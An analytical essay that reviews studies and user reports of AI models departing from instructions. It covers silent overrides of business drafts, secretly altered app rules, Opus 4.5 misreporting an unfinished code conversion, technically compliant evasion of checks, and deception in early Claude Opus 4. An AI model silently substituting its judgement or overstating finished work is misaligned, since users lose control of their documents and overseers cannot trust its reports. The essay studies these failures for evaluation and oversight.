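A model that disagrees with an instruction can obey it, ask about it, or write what it thinks the user should have wanted and deliver that as the finished work. *I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) measured how often the last of these happens with business documents. The study gave 15 models 145 requests from 12 areas of business, for a total of 2,175 runs. The requests were lawful and clear, and included drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated, writing a staff policy and updating an internal programming interface.

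By AlShikh's standard, a model should either write what the user requested or keep any changes it suggests clearly separate from the main draft. A draft that weakens or alters the instruction without flagging the change is a silent override. In a constructed example, a supplier asks for this clause:

> The client pays within 15 days of each invoice. If a payment is late, the supplier may suspend the service at once.

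| What the model returns | How it counts |
|---|---|
| The clause as requested | Instruction followed |
| The clause as requested, and below the draft a note recommending ten days' notice before suspension | Instruction followed, with a flagged suggestion |
| A clause that requires ten days' notice before suspension, introduced as the one the supplier asked for | Silent override |

Many lawyers would probably prefer the clause with the notice period. But a supplier that signs it without spotting the change will breach the contract if it suspends the service the day after a missed payment.

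### Two models far above the rest

| Model | Silent overrides in 145 requests | Rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62 | 42.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 43 | 29.7 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 20 | 13.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 18 | 12.4 |
| Average of the other 11 models | about 6 | 4.5 |

Together, the two Claude models silently overrode 36.2 per cent of requests, compared with 5.8 per cent for the other 13 models. Chance cannot plausibly explain a difference that large, even with only one run per model and request.

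Leaving out incomplete runs raises the Claude rates slightly, to 46.3 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 35.8 per cent for Fable 5.2. That implies about 11 missing results for Opus and 25 for Fable. It also narrows the gap between them from 13 points to about 10, so Fable's advantage is less certain than it appears in the table.

The difference between Claude and the other models was widest in four areas. All figures are percentages.

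| Area | Two Claude models | Other 13 models |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | 70.8 | 19.9 |
| Human resources | 66.7 | 5.1 |
| Healthcare operations | 65.4 | 5.9 |
| Financial and wealth management | 65.4 | 6.5 |

These percentages are consistent with 12 or 13 requests per area. If so, 67 of Claude's 105 overrides came from these four areas. In the other eight areas, the Claude models overrode about 20 per cent of requests and the other models about 4 per cent. Claude's rate therefore depends heavily on the subject, but it is well above the other models' rate in the other eight areas too.

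AlShikh has a commercial interest in the result, as chief technology officer and co-founder of Writer, which sells AI systems to large companies. According to AI Engineer's *When Vectors Break Down* (2025), Writer's platform includes its own Palmyra language models and also supports models from other developers. Writer therefore competes with Anthropic for business customers.

The study's figures given here all come from its abstract, which includes no sample drafts and does not explain how AlShikh chose the requests or graded the results. Strict grading alone would probably not produce such a gap, because it would raise the rates of all 15 models, but a set of requests that Claude was especially likely to soften could. Because the requests may not be typical, 42.8 per cent is not an estimate of how often Claude Opus 5.5 alters ordinary business documents.

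### Why inability is an unlikely cause

The difficulty of the task doesn't explain these departures well, though it plausibly explains many of those in games and programs. A clause that allows immediate suspension is no harder to write than one that requires notice. The two models that did worst, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, are among the most capable models of late 2026. The other 13 avoided silent overrides in about 94 per cent of their runs, although some of those runs may have been open refusals.

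Models also change documents by accident. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) reports that models working on a user's documents introduce sparse but severe errors without warning, and that the damage builds up over a long interaction. But the strongest models would probably make fewer such errors, and accidents should strengthen a contract term about as often as they weaken it. Counting AlShikh's overrides in each direction would test whether they were accidental.

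The more likely cause is something the Claude models learned in training. They may add notice periods by default, since most contracts contain them. The legal results give this some support, because the other models also overrode instructions fairly often there. But the other models rarely did so in human resources and healthcare, although they presumably learned from similar text. Documents in those areas can harm an employee or a patient, so a trained concern for the people affected seems to explain Claude's rate better.

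Anthropic trains Claude to use judgement. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Claude should behave, mostly gives Claude considerations to weigh in reaching "holistic judgments" and contains comparatively few fixed rules. Anthropic hopes that Claude will understand its situation well enough to work out such rules itself. Anthropic reports on its Alignment Science blog that training on examples of good behaviour is often not enough, and that teaching Claude to explain why some actions are better than others works better. Even training on fictional stories about admirable AIs improved its behaviour in quite different situations.

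Training that carries over so widely could also affect how a model drafts a payment clause, even though the user wanted no moral judgement there. Nobody has shown that this happened, and showing it would require a record of the model's reasoning from before it wrote the draft.

If trained judgement causes these overrides, greater capability alone will not remove them and may make the altered text more persuasive. But the results don't show that overrides rise with capability. Fable 5.2, the more capable of the two Claude models, had the lower override rate of the two, and GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Neon had far lower rates than either. How a developer trains its models seems to matter more than how capable they are.

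Model families other than Claude also replace what a user asked for. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) describes a test in which a model spent ten turns helping a founder prepare to take a company public. The founder then decided to keep it private and asked the model to write an email telling the board. The researchers ran this conversation 15 times with each model.

| Model | No email | Different document | Requested email |
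|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini | 3 | 11 | 1 |
| GLM | 0 | 8 | 7 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older model, was the least compliant, but the founder could see that there was no email. A document that differs from the one requested is riskier because a busy user might send it. These counts come from a single conversation in which the user had just changed course, so some models may have treated the decision as tentative. In another scenario, models delivered a message about rehiring in 197 of 270 runs. Most of the changes the researchers examined there softened the message's wording but kept its central decision.

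Models that break a rule also usually mention it in their reasoning. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), agents recommended suppliers under a regulation that required certified ones. They broke the rule in 6,743 trials, and their stated reasoning mentioned the regulation in 96.0 per cent of these. In the other 4.0 per cent, they recommended an uncertified supplier on grounds such as cost or quality alone, without mentioning the regulation. Mistral Small failed to mention it in 7.4 per cent of its violations, the highest share of any model, although it ranked second for compliance. Llama 4 ranked third and had the lowest share, at 1.6 per cent.

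These figures are shares of violations, so they are not comparable with AlShikh's, which are shares of all requests. They suggest that following rules and disclosing violations are separate behaviours, and that a developer would have to measure and train both.

### The complaints of November 2026

About a week before AlShikh's study appeared, users began to complain publicly that Claude was secretly spoiling their work. *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026), on the technology site Gizmodo, describes the main cases. Pietro Schirano, a startup founder, wrote that Claude models sabotage machine-learning research "at every stage". He had built an add-on that sends such work to OpenAI's and Google's models instead.

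Keeper AI, a dating company run by Jake Kozloski, wanted its software to take account of users' racial preferences and estimate their IQ. Kozloski says Claude silently added rules that ignored users' stated preferences about skin tone, and deliberately damaged the IQ estimates. In the record he posted, the agent seems to agree to add the racial policy, then removes it without saying so. Many people would object to such a product, and Claude could have declined to build it. But if his account is accurate, Claude instead overrode the company's instructions without telling anyone.

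Edwin Wee Arbus, of Anthropic's communications team, replied that Claude "has not been trained to sabotage work" and sometimes makes mistakes (Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Denies Claims That Claude is Trained To Sabotage Work*, 2026). Arbus wrote that some of the complaints looked like what Anthropic calls overcaution, in which Claude becomes too attached to rules it made for itself during a long task. Users can ask Claude to review and remove these rules, and Anthropic is working to reduce the problem in future models.

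This reply denies a motive but is compatible with much of what users described. An agent that silently follows its own rule instead of the user's instruction has overridden that instruction, whether or not anyone intended it to. The explanation also fits AlShikh's results poorly, because those requests appear to be single pieces of drafting, which leave a model little time to build up its own rules.

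Users had some reason to be suspicious. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that reduced its effectiveness on some AI development work, and stated in the model's documentation that users would not see them operating. Pearl notes that, after an angry reaction, the company apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff".

Anthropic handled Fable 5.2 differently. It announced that it had limited some of the model's AI research skills during training, including writing low-level code for AI chips, and that it does not weaken the model's research skills while people are using it. This disclosed limit may explain a poor result on such code, but it would not explain a dating app whose rules had changed.

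Outsiders cannot settle what happened in these cases. Breunig (2026), in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*, notes that the public evidence consists of screenshots and second-hand accounts, with no full traces or repeatable experiments. A full trace, containing the user's instructions, the files the agent read, its reasoning and every edit, would let a reader check whether a rule came from Claude, an old instruction file or a remark the user had forgotten. Breunig had also seen silent changes to experiments from GPT and GLM models, and even from models with their guardrails removed, and attributes them to the tendency of recent models to act on their own initiative. Some of the changes that users noticed may therefore have had nothing to do with caution.

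### What a model's admission is worth

AlShikh challenged the Claude models on 65 of their overrides, over four turns of conversation. In 75.4 per cent of these cases, the model explicitly admitted that it had substituted its own judgement. In another 20.0 per cent, it deflected, denied the change or kept its caveats. Schirano likewise reported that Claude would admit to a mistake when confronted.

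Such an admission is weak evidence of why the model made the change. When a user asks why a clause changed, the model generates new text based on a conversation that contains the request, the draft and signs that the user is unhappy. "I substituted my own judgement" is a plausible reply to that conversation, whatever produced the original wording. Unless the software has kept the model's earlier reasoning, the model may have no more information about the cause than the user does.

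Models also tend to give in when criticised. Breunig suggests pretending to be angry after a model has done good work, and predicts that it will apologise anyway. Camassa and Shiller's experiment gives another reason for doubt, because several models were poor at predicting whether they would follow an instruction.

How much an admission should count depends on how often a model would make one if the change had been an accident:

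odds after = odds before × P( admits | judgement ) / P( admits | accident )

Suppose judgement and accident seem equally likely at first, and a model that acted on its judgement says so 75 per cent of the time. If a model that had slipped would say the same 70 per cent of the time, the statement raises the probability of judgement from 50 to only 52 per cent. If a model that had slipped would say it 10 per cent of the time, the probability rises to 88 per cent.

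AlShikh's figure of 75.4 per cent does not show which case is closer to the truth. A researcher could test this by making the same accusation about drafts with a planted error that looks accidental, and about drafts that follow the instruction exactly. A denial is hard to interpret for the same reason.

Asking the model is still useful for finding out what changed, because the user can check the answer against the document. It may also bring up a forgotten remark that influenced the model. A better way to learn the cause is to vary the request, for instance by asking for a clause that lets the client stop paying at once if the service fails. A model that adds a notice period to both this clause and the supplier's is probably following a drafting habit. If it softens only the supplier's clause, which hurts the client, it is more likely to be acting on a view of who needs protection.

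### What the companies' own rules allow

Anthropic's constitution gives Claude considerable room to disagree with an instruction, but does not allow it to change the work without notice. According to a passage quoted in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, a commentary on the document, if Claude helps with all or part of a task, it should either do its best or make clear where it is falling short. It should not deliberately deliver something worse while implying that this is the best it can do. Claude does not have to give its reasons, but it should disclose that it isn't fully helping.

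OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2026 comes to much the same result, with its advice to raise the concern and let the user decide.

Neither document permits the model to change the supplier's clause without saying so. Under Anthropic's rule, Claude could decline to write the clause, or write a softer one and say that it differs from the request. Under OpenAI's rule, the model would normally write the clause as requested and mention the reasons to include a notice period. The supplier keeps control of the contract either way, but OpenAI's approach gives more weight to the instruction.

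Anthropic's passage governs what Claude chooses to do, but the company chose the hidden safeguards in Fable 5. A user who received weaker work without being told would have had difficulty telling whether Claude or the company had made that choice.

A disclosure rule also works only when the model detects that it has changed something. A model can report a clause it softened on purpose, and training could reward it for doing so. But if it wrote the notice period out of habit, it may not detect the change until something makes it compare the finished draft with the request.

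## Four views on whether the errors will shrink

Whether models will depart from instructions less often as they improve depends on why they do it. Accidental errors in drafting a contract should become rarer, but a trained preference for gentler terms might not. Researchers and users have proposed four explanations, which lead to different predictions. All four could be partly right, because a model may drop a word for one reason and rewrite a contract for another.

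### Departures as a lack of ability

The most optimistic view is that models depart from instructions because they lack the ability to follow them. They lose track of an instruction, misjudge whether it applies or fail to work out what follows from it. More capable models are less prone to each of these failures, so each generation should make fewer errors on the same work.

A reader states this view clearly in a reply to Kaj Sotala's *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* (2025), an essay that argues the opposite. The reader writes that well-known weaknesses, such as losing track of a game board or being inconsistent over a long exchange, "are just reliability issues, and are improving with scale". They had once collected the strongest challenges to the generality of language models, and four months later performance on those challenges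 had improved dramatically. But the reader is less sure about tasks that differ from anything in training, and sees reasonable arguments on both sides.

Developers report results that fit this view. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that the company removed over 80 per cent of Claude Code's system prompt for its more advanced models, which suggests that they need fewer reminders. In a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, Anthropic describes it as significantly more capable than any earlier model and apparently the best-aligned it had released. Scores on IFScale rose within a year from about two thirds of 500 required words to all of them, which is stronger evidence because a program counted the words.

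One model was both the most capable and the best behaved, but that doesn't show that capability improved its behaviour, because Anthropic was also training directly for good behaviour. The main problem for this view is that models sometimes depart from instructions they are clearly able to follow. The models that most often rewrote business documents without notice were among the most capable of late 2026, and the clauses they changed were easy to write.

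A defender of this view could reply that knowing when to follow an instruction as written is itself an ability. That may be true, but if every departure counts as a lack of some ability, the view no longer predicts anything. To test it, researchers would have to measure the ability separately, for example by checking whether a model can write the clause when the client and the supplier swap places.

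### Tasks that resemble a familiar template

Sotala thinks that language models mostly fit new problems to patterns they have already learned. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Language models fail at some tasks that are much easier than others they can do.
2. Their training must have included many tasks similar to the ones they fail.
3. If they had learned general skills from that training, they would succeed at these tasks too.
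4. They have therefore learned something narrower, which works only when a task is close enough to their training.

On this view, developers can fix any particular failure by training on it, but similar failures will keep appearing on new tasks.

In one of his examples, from early 2025, he asked Claude to act as a coach and always follow explicit rules, including "Ask exactly one question at a time" and a limit of one paragraph per response. Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 3.7 kept asking several questions and writing several paragraphs, even when 3.7 reasoned at length first. The GPT versions he had tried, up to GPT-4o, did the same. A more emphatic prompt, which told the model to stop writing once its answer contained a question mark, didn't fix this. GPT-4.5 seemed to comply in one brief test.

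Sotala's explanation is that coaches in the training text usually ask several questions at once, so the model retrieves that template and fills in the details. He takes the idea of templates from Thane Ruthenis, who compares using them to filling an outline with paper cut-outs instead of colouring it in. A large collection of cut-outs can come close to any outline, but an unusual outline needs many more pieces.

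The same thing happened when he wrote fiction with Claude. One story took place on a planet where most people were hundreds of years old, but its main character was in their teens or early twenties. Claude kept giving the character "decades" or "centuries" of experience, once only about 1,000 tokens after the text had mentioned the character's age.

Sotala first put the chance that reasoning models would leave the overall picture unchanged at about 70 per cent. In the discussion that followed, he cut it to at most 30 per cent after listing ways a model could catch such errors itself. With the coaching prompt, for example, it could check each instruction before answering.

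Readers also reported retests over the following months. The sliding puzzle in the table has six pieces and three gaps on a three-by-three grid, and the shortest solution takes 15 moves.

| Model | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| o1 and o3 | Sliding puzzle | Solved it by writing a search program |
| o4-mini, high effort | Sliding puzzle | Gave a valid solution in 15 moves |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Sliding puzzle | Chose a suitable search method, didn't run it, and answered 23 |
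| Claude Opus 4 | Checking a coach's messages against a limit of ten sentences | Repeatedly marked shorter messages as violations |
| GPT-5 | Noughts and crosses | Lost in the same way as earlier models |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | Noughts and crosses | Blocked the usual trap and won |

These are single attempts by individuals, and none repeats the coaching prompt. They suggest that reasoning and the ability to run code removed several of the original failures. But Opus 4's mistake, which Sotala reported himself, is the kind of new and puzzling error he had expected.

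He had also written that later models passing his tests would give "zero evidence" of general ability. This seems unfair at first, because if a failure counts in favour of a view, a success should count against it. Suppose someone is 50 per cent confident in the template view, thinks a failure as likely as a success, and would become 70 per cent confident after a failure. To be consistent, that person must fall to 30 per cent after a success, so that the average stays at 50.

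Publishing a test makes a pass weaker evidence of general ability, because developers can train on the test. A pass is informative only if a model with general ability is much more likely to pass than a model specially trained on the test. If the first would pass a published test 95 per cent of the time and the second 90 per cent of the time, a pass raises the probability of general ability from 50 to only 51 per cent. Sotala is therefore nearly right about his own examples. With an unpublished test, the chances might be 90 and 30 per cent, and a pass would raise the probability from 50 to 75 per cent.

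*Question the Premise* (Sutton, 2025) describes one such test, which the journalist Kelsey Piper had kept secret. She showed models a complicated chess position and asked for the move that gives immediate checkmate, although there wasn't one. In April 2025, o4-mini at high effort became the first model to pass, after about seven minutes of reasoning. Other trick questions in its training may have helped, but this is much better evidence than a pass on a published puzzle. The test also requires a relevant skill, noticing that a request rests on a false assumption.

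The broad claim that models can't cope with anything new looks much weaker in late 2026 than it did in early 2025. A narrower claim, that models are less reliable the more unusual the request, has held up better. *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, a letter in the AI researcher Andrew Ng's newsletter, partly supports this narrower claim, describing the process of improving models' knowledge as more piecemeal than most people realise.

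The template view has a serious weakness, which the reply quoted earlier identifies. Nobody has a principled way to tell in advance what is new to a model trained on a large part of everything people have written. If researchers call a task new only after a model fails it, the view can explain any result. They would need to choose a measure of novelty beforehand, as in the chess study that sorted positions by how often they had occurred in master games.

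### Work that looks successful

The third account is about what training rewards. Ryan Greenblatt set it out in April 2026 in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published by Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. He bases it mainly on his own work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which often oversold their results, left out problems, or stopped early and reported that they had finished. When a task had fuzzy or complex constraints, the models very often relaxed those constraints and only sometimes mentioned it. He calls the general tendency apparent-success-seeking.

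His argument begins with how reinforcement learning scores a model's work. When a program can check the work, the score follows its real quality quite closely. When nothing can check it properly, the score depends more on how good the work looks. A simple way to write this is

score = *c* × *q* + (1 − *c*) × *a*

where *q* is the real quality, *a* is the apparent quality and *c* is the part of the score that depends on real checking. Suppose a careful report that admits a gap has *q* = 0.6 and *a* = 0.5, while a polished one that hides the gap has *q* = 0.5 and *a* = 0.9.

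| Share of the score from real checking | Careful report | Polished report |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| 30% | 0.53 | 0.78 |

With these invented numbers, training favours the careful report only when *c* is above 0.8. The example illustrates how the same method could teach good habits on easily tested code and bad ones on research or writing.

Greenblatt describes asking Opus 4.5 to convert a project to asynchronous code, which lets a program do other work while it waits, and to make the program interruptible at certain points. The model wrote asynchronous versions of most of the functions, but the program kept using the old ones and could not be interrupted. The existing tests passed because they still ran the old code. In its report, the model said the old functions were there for "backward compatibility". When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had done the conversion, it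 said it hadn't.

In *Claude's malicious compliance and normalization of deviance*, another user tried to guard against lapses by telling Claude to reread a file of coding rules and then print an exact sentence confirming that it had. Claude later began to defeat the purpose of this instruction while technically obeying it, and the user didn't notice at the time. A fixed sentence is easy to produce without doing the work it confirms, so it is poor evidence that the model did the work.

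Greenblatt thought there was about a 70 per cent chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year, or at least no longer be one of the main obstacles to using the models. He put the chance of its being virtually eliminated at about 45 per cent. If the first estimate includes the second, they imply about a 25 per cent chance of a large but incomplete improvement and a 30 per cent chance of no large improvement.

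These forecasts apply only to tasks that are as hard for the future model as his tasks were for Opus 4.5 and 4.6, as difficult to check, and as unlike the work that Anthropic mainly trains for. He also assumes that users will give the agent as much independence as it can manage. He thinks similar behaviour will very likely persist in work that is very difficult to check, where experts often disagree and judging an answer may be little easier than producing it. He expects the noticeable problems to improve first, because companies lose business when a coding agent obviously fails to finish, but he doubts that commercial pressure alone will fix the others.

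The year ends in April 2027, so the forecasts are still open, though there have been some partial updates. *Claude Mythos Preview was mocked by Greenblatt and Kokotajlo* notes that Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.7 has ten pages on Mythos Preview's misbehaviour, and finds the account similar in spirit to Greenblatt's. Its writer had Claude Opus 4.7 look for parallels, so the comparison is less independent than it could be. Greenblatt had guessed from public documents that Mythos Preview would behave somewhat, but not hugely, better than its predecessors.

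Greenblatt was particularly confident that unjustified early stopping would improve. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* has advice for users whose agent ends its turn before the work is done, which shows that the problem still exists in late 2026, but not how common it is.

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, is more optimistic about training. In *Alignment is not solved*, he recalls that early versions of Claude Opus 4 had record rates of deception, which Anthropic mostly reduced before release. He had worried that expanding reinforcement learning would make such behaviour worse, but he now thinks there is solid evidence that developers can manage the behaviour as they expand it. If he is right, bad incentives in training need not produce bad behaviour in the finished model.

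Leike's main evidence comes from automated audits. One model plays out a scenario designed to tempt another into misbehaving, such as running a shopping assistant for the dark web, and a third judges the result. He calls this measure very imperfect. It probably detects flagrant misconduct better than it detects a report that leaves out a failed step. Greenblatt also suspects that developers improve their scores on existing measures more than they improve behaviour elsewhere.

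It is also hard to predict errors from how easy the work is to check. Models have changed contract clauses, even though anyone can compare a clause with the instruction behind it. On this account, errors depend on what the graders checked during training, which outsiders rarely know. Greenblatt's evidence is also limited because he often gives agents unusually hard and independent work, which he acknowledges makes these problems more common. In many of his examples, he also can't fully separate bad incentives from a lack of ability.

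### Choices that nobody asked the model to make

An agent that works for hours must make many small decisions, and users complain if it keeps asking about them. Breunig argues that developers have responded by making models more proactive. A proactive model fills each gap using its instructions, what it finds in the project and what was common in its training. This looks like good initiative when the user likes the choices, and like incompetence or even sabotage when they don't. He concludes that users must spell out, in the prompt or in the project itself, anything they want done differently from the model's default.

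On this account, departures become rarer for people who want the usual thing and may become more common for everyone else. Breunig adds that developers have trouble noticing the problem because their own engineers help determine what the models treat as normal, so even those engineers' vague prompts tend to work.

He encountered the problem while running unusual machine-learning experiments with Claude. When he made an offhand remark or raised a question he wanted to save for later, Claude would change many variables in the next run without telling him. He then had to find the changes and repeat the experiment. Claude seems to have treated his remarks as instructions, so these errors came from too much obedience as well as too much initiative.

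Breunig largely stopped the silent changes by giving the agent a short written method that required it to base each hypothesis on observations, test it with an experiment, and change one thing at a time. He observes that people who use ready-made software for automated research seldom have the problem, because that software includes similar instructions. He gives no before-and-after counts, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

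Other users' experiences fit his description. The programmer Simon Willison gave Claude Fable 5 a one-line request about a web page. The model set up a small server, added code to the page to measure a text box, and had the server save the measurements to a file the model could read. These steps were clever and may well have been useful, but Willison had not requested them. A user with stricter rules about what an agent may run would have needed to state those rules first.

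Svihla (2026), in *Using Opus 5 Without Going Insane*, found that even stating a preference effectively could take several attempts. Claude Opus 5 kept ending its answers with an extra paragraph of remarks. When he told it not to add caveats, it reworded them. He mostly solved the problem by listing seven banned openings and telling the model not to rephrase them to get around the list.

Defaults also change between versions of a model. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, compares that prompt with Fable 5.0's. The older prompt told Claude to write reports and explanations without bullet points unless the user asked for them. The newer one allows lists whenever they help with clarity, and requires Claude to always honour explicit requests for minimal formatting. A user who had relied on getting plain prose by default would now have to ask for it.

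Anthropic's large cut to Claude Code's system prompt seems to count against this view, since the prompt should have grown if more capable models needed more spelled out. But Breunig's point about developers could explain the cut. Anthropic can train its preferences into the model and then delete them from the prompt, while a customer with other preferences still has to write them down. Tracking the length of instruction files at companies that don't train models would show whether this explanation is better than the alternative, that more capable models need fewer instructions.

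Even spelling something out doesn't always work. In O'Reilly's *My AI kept pushing me to ship so I asked it why*, a developer describes telling Claude that an open-source project had no deadline and that every outstanding fix would go into the current release. Claude still behaved as if time were short. The template view explains this better than a missing preference does, because the instruction was clear.

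### Fewer errors per task, more errors in total

People can disagree about whether errors are shrinking because they count different things. The total number of departures is

departures = number of tasks × departures per task

If a more reliable model persuades people to delegate more work, the first factor can rise faster than the second falls. Anthropic reports that people and companies use Mythos Preview more autonomously than any model before it, so this is a realistic concern. In this constructed example, a team replaces an old agent with a better one:

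| | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks per week | 20 | 200 |
| Departures per task | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Departures per week | 10 | 20 |
| Share that the team notices | 90% | 60% |
| Unnoticed departures per week | 1 | 8 |

The new agent departs from instructions one-fifth as often per task, but it does ten times as many tasks, so the team now has twice as many departures to deal with. The team also misses eight times as many departures as before, because it can't review ten times the work with the same care. Departures per task would have to fall tenfold to keep the total level.

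Longer tasks have a similar effect. A model that makes 50 decisions per task and departs from the instructions in 2 per cent of them departs once per task on average. Its successor might make 1,000 decisions per task and depart in only 0.2 per cent of them. The rate per decision is a tenth of what it was, but the average task now contains two departures.

The new agent can still be a good choice, since the team gets far more work done. But a developer can correctly report that errors per task fell by 80 per cent while a customer sees twice as many errors in total. The ability view is mainly about errors on a given task, whereas Breunig is concerned with everything an agent does unasked, which grows with the amount of work.

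### Observations that would separate the views

Most tests give the same tasks to successive models. Greenblatt argues that this can mislead, because misbehaviour appears mostly near the limit of what a model can do, and the limit moves. Suppose the chance of a departure depends only on how far a task's difficulty *d* exceeds a model's ability *a*:

P( departure ) = σ( *d* − *a* )

When a model's ability rises from 0 to 2, the rate at which it departs from instructions on tasks of difficulty 0 falls from 50 per cent to 12 per cent. If users respond by giving it tasks of difficulty 2, the rate returns to 50 per cent. A test fixed at difficulty 0 correctly shows the improvement, but users who always work near the model's limit see no change in the rate.

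A test could instead match the difficulty of tasks to each model's ability. Researchers would choose tasks that the model completes about half the time, add constraints well within its ability, such as a ban on editing certain files, and count how many it broke and how many of those it reported. If the formula is right, greater ability alone can't lower the rate on such a test, so any fall would have to come from something else, such as better grading during training. Greenblatt's forecast of 70 per cent is therefore largely about how developers will train their models.

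The table lists comparisons that would help distinguish the views. All but the first should use tasks of equal difficulty relative to the model's ability.

| View | Comparison | Supporting result |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of ability | Older and newer models on the same unpublished tasks | Departures fall on every kind of task |
| Familiar templates | Usual and unusual versions of a task | The gap stays as wide in newer models |
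| Apparent success | Work that a program can check and work that only an expert can judge | The gap persists or widens in newer models |
| Unrequested choices | The same request with and without the user's preference stated | Stating the preference removes most departures |

The experiment with outdated instruction files already provides some evidence of the last kind. One extra sentence reversed most of the agents' choices. This supports Breunig's view for conflicts that a user can foresee, but we can infer little from it about choices the user doesn't know the agent will face.

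The timing of progress could also be informative. If departures come from many separate gaps in ability or training, they should disappear gradually, at different times for different tasks. *4 scenarios and 2 modifiers*, an essay from October 2025, considers cases where models repeat a mistake even after having time to reflect. It predicts that if such failures ever end, they will end abruptly, because of some change in how models work internally. A sudden improvement across unrelated, unpublished tests would suggest that the failures had a common cause, as one would expect under the template view.

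Progress so far has been uneven. GPT-5.5, for example, had very different results on word lists and letter counting. This fits gradual, piecemeal improvement better than a single change affecting every kind of task, but the two tests measure such different skills that other errors could still have a common cause.

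## Deciding how far to rely on the output

Whether departures from instructions are a practical problem depends on how often they occur, how many go unnoticed, how much harm each one does, and how much effort checking takes. A team can rely heavily on a model that often departs from instructions if the mistakes are easy to spot and do little harm, but it may still need to check a model that rarely does so closely if one mistake could wipe out customers' accounts.

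### What a check is worth

Suppose a task has a chance *p* of containing an error that would otherwise go unnoticed, the error costs *L*, and a check catches a share *d* of such errors. The most that anyone should pay for the check is

value of the check = *p* × *d* × *L*

If a firm uses a model to draft contracts, and each contract has a 2 per cent chance of containing an error that costs $5,000, the expected loss is $100 per contract. A lawyer's check that catches 80 per cent of these errors would reduce that loss by $80, so it is worth paying for if it costs less than $80 per contract.

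The true limit is a little lower, because checking creates more work. If each caught error costs $200 to repair, the limit falls by $3.20 per contract. If the lawyer also questions 10 per cent of the sound contracts, at $50 each, it falls by another $4.90, to about $72.

Now suppose the firm switches to a model with a tenth of the error rate and uses it for ten times as many contracts. The table excludes repairs and false alarms.

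| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts per month | 100 | 1,000 |
| Chance of an error in each | 2% | 0.2% |
| Expected errors per month | 2 | 2 |
| Most that a check is worth | $80 | $8 |
| Expected errors that reach clients if a check costs $50 | 0.4 | 2 |

The expected number of errors is unchanged. But a $50 check that was worthwhile with the old model costs far more than it saves with the new one, so a sensible firm stops checking, and five times as many errors reach clients. The firm still gains because its expected cost per contract falls from $70 to $10, but its clients may reasonably feel that the service has got worse.

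Expected losses are a poor guide to rare disasters. A 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $1 million also works out at $100 per task, but that one loss could close a small firm. Such a rate is also very hard to measure. Even 30,000 tasks without a disaster would not quite rule it out, since a model with that rate would have a 5 per cent chance of completing them all without one. For errors of this kind, it is usually better to limit what the agent can do, for instance by withholding permission to delete live data.

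### A C function translated into Python

The size of *p* depends partly on the request. *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, a December 2025 article by an engineer at the security company Trail of Bits, argues that language models differ from compilers, the programs that turn code into machine instructions. A compiler preserves the meaning of a program, whereas a language model offers no such guarantee and may answer the same request differently each time. The article therefore disputes a popular comparison between the two, which suggests that programmers may soon stop reading code, as they stopped reading machine instructions once they trusted compilers.

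The engineer asked Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 to translate this function from the language C into Python:

```c
int increment(int n) {
    return n + 1;
}
```

All three gave the same answer:

```python
def increment(n: int) -> int:
    return n + 1
```

On most computers, the largest value of an `int` in C is 2,147,483,647. C does not define what happens when a program adds one to it. The result may wrap round to a large negative number, or the program may crash. Python's integers have no such limit, so the translated function returns 2,147,483,648, and none of the models' output mentioned the difference.

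It is debatable whether the models made a mistake. The two functions agree on every input for which C defines an answer, and C permits anything on the one remaining input. The article accepts that nobody could translate the function exactly without knowing what the original programmer intended. The input may never get that high, or another part of the program may rely on the number wrapping round. The request is therefore underspecified, and one more sentence from the user would settle it. The models' only real fault was to leave out a short warning, which hardly matters in a program that counts page views but might in one that handles payments.

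The contrast with compilers is also weaker than it looks. Two C compilers can treat the same overflow differently and both be correct. The article also mentions that cryptographic code should take the same time on every input, or an attacker can learn secrets by timing it, but most languages give programmers no way to state this requirement. A compiler preserves the meaning that the language defines, which can be less than the programmer intended. Its great advantage is that this definition is written down, so others can test the compiler against it.

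The same article describes a case where this kind of check worked. A developer ran Vendetect, a tool the engineer had written to find copied code, and it crashed. Claude blamed a complicated function and rewrote it. The crash disappeared, and Claude's explanation seemed plausible even to the engineer, but the tool now found nothing and its existing tests failed. The real cause was a pair of files whose names differed only in capitalization, which an ordinary Mac cannot store in the same folder. A reviewer who relied on the explanation would probably have accepted the change.

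### A million checks that already existed

Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript outside a browser. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Claude to translate all 535,496 lines of it from the programming language Zig into Rust. The work took 11 days, with about 64 copies of Claude running at a time, and would have cost around $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

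Sumner could trust so much unfamiliar code largely because Bun already had excellent tests. They were written in a third language, TypeScript, so they ran on the new version just as they had on the old one. On one Linux system they made 1,386,826 checks. Sumner accepted the translation only after every test had passed on every platform and he had confirmed that none were being skipped. When the tests didn't settle what the new program should do, he could still refer to the old one.

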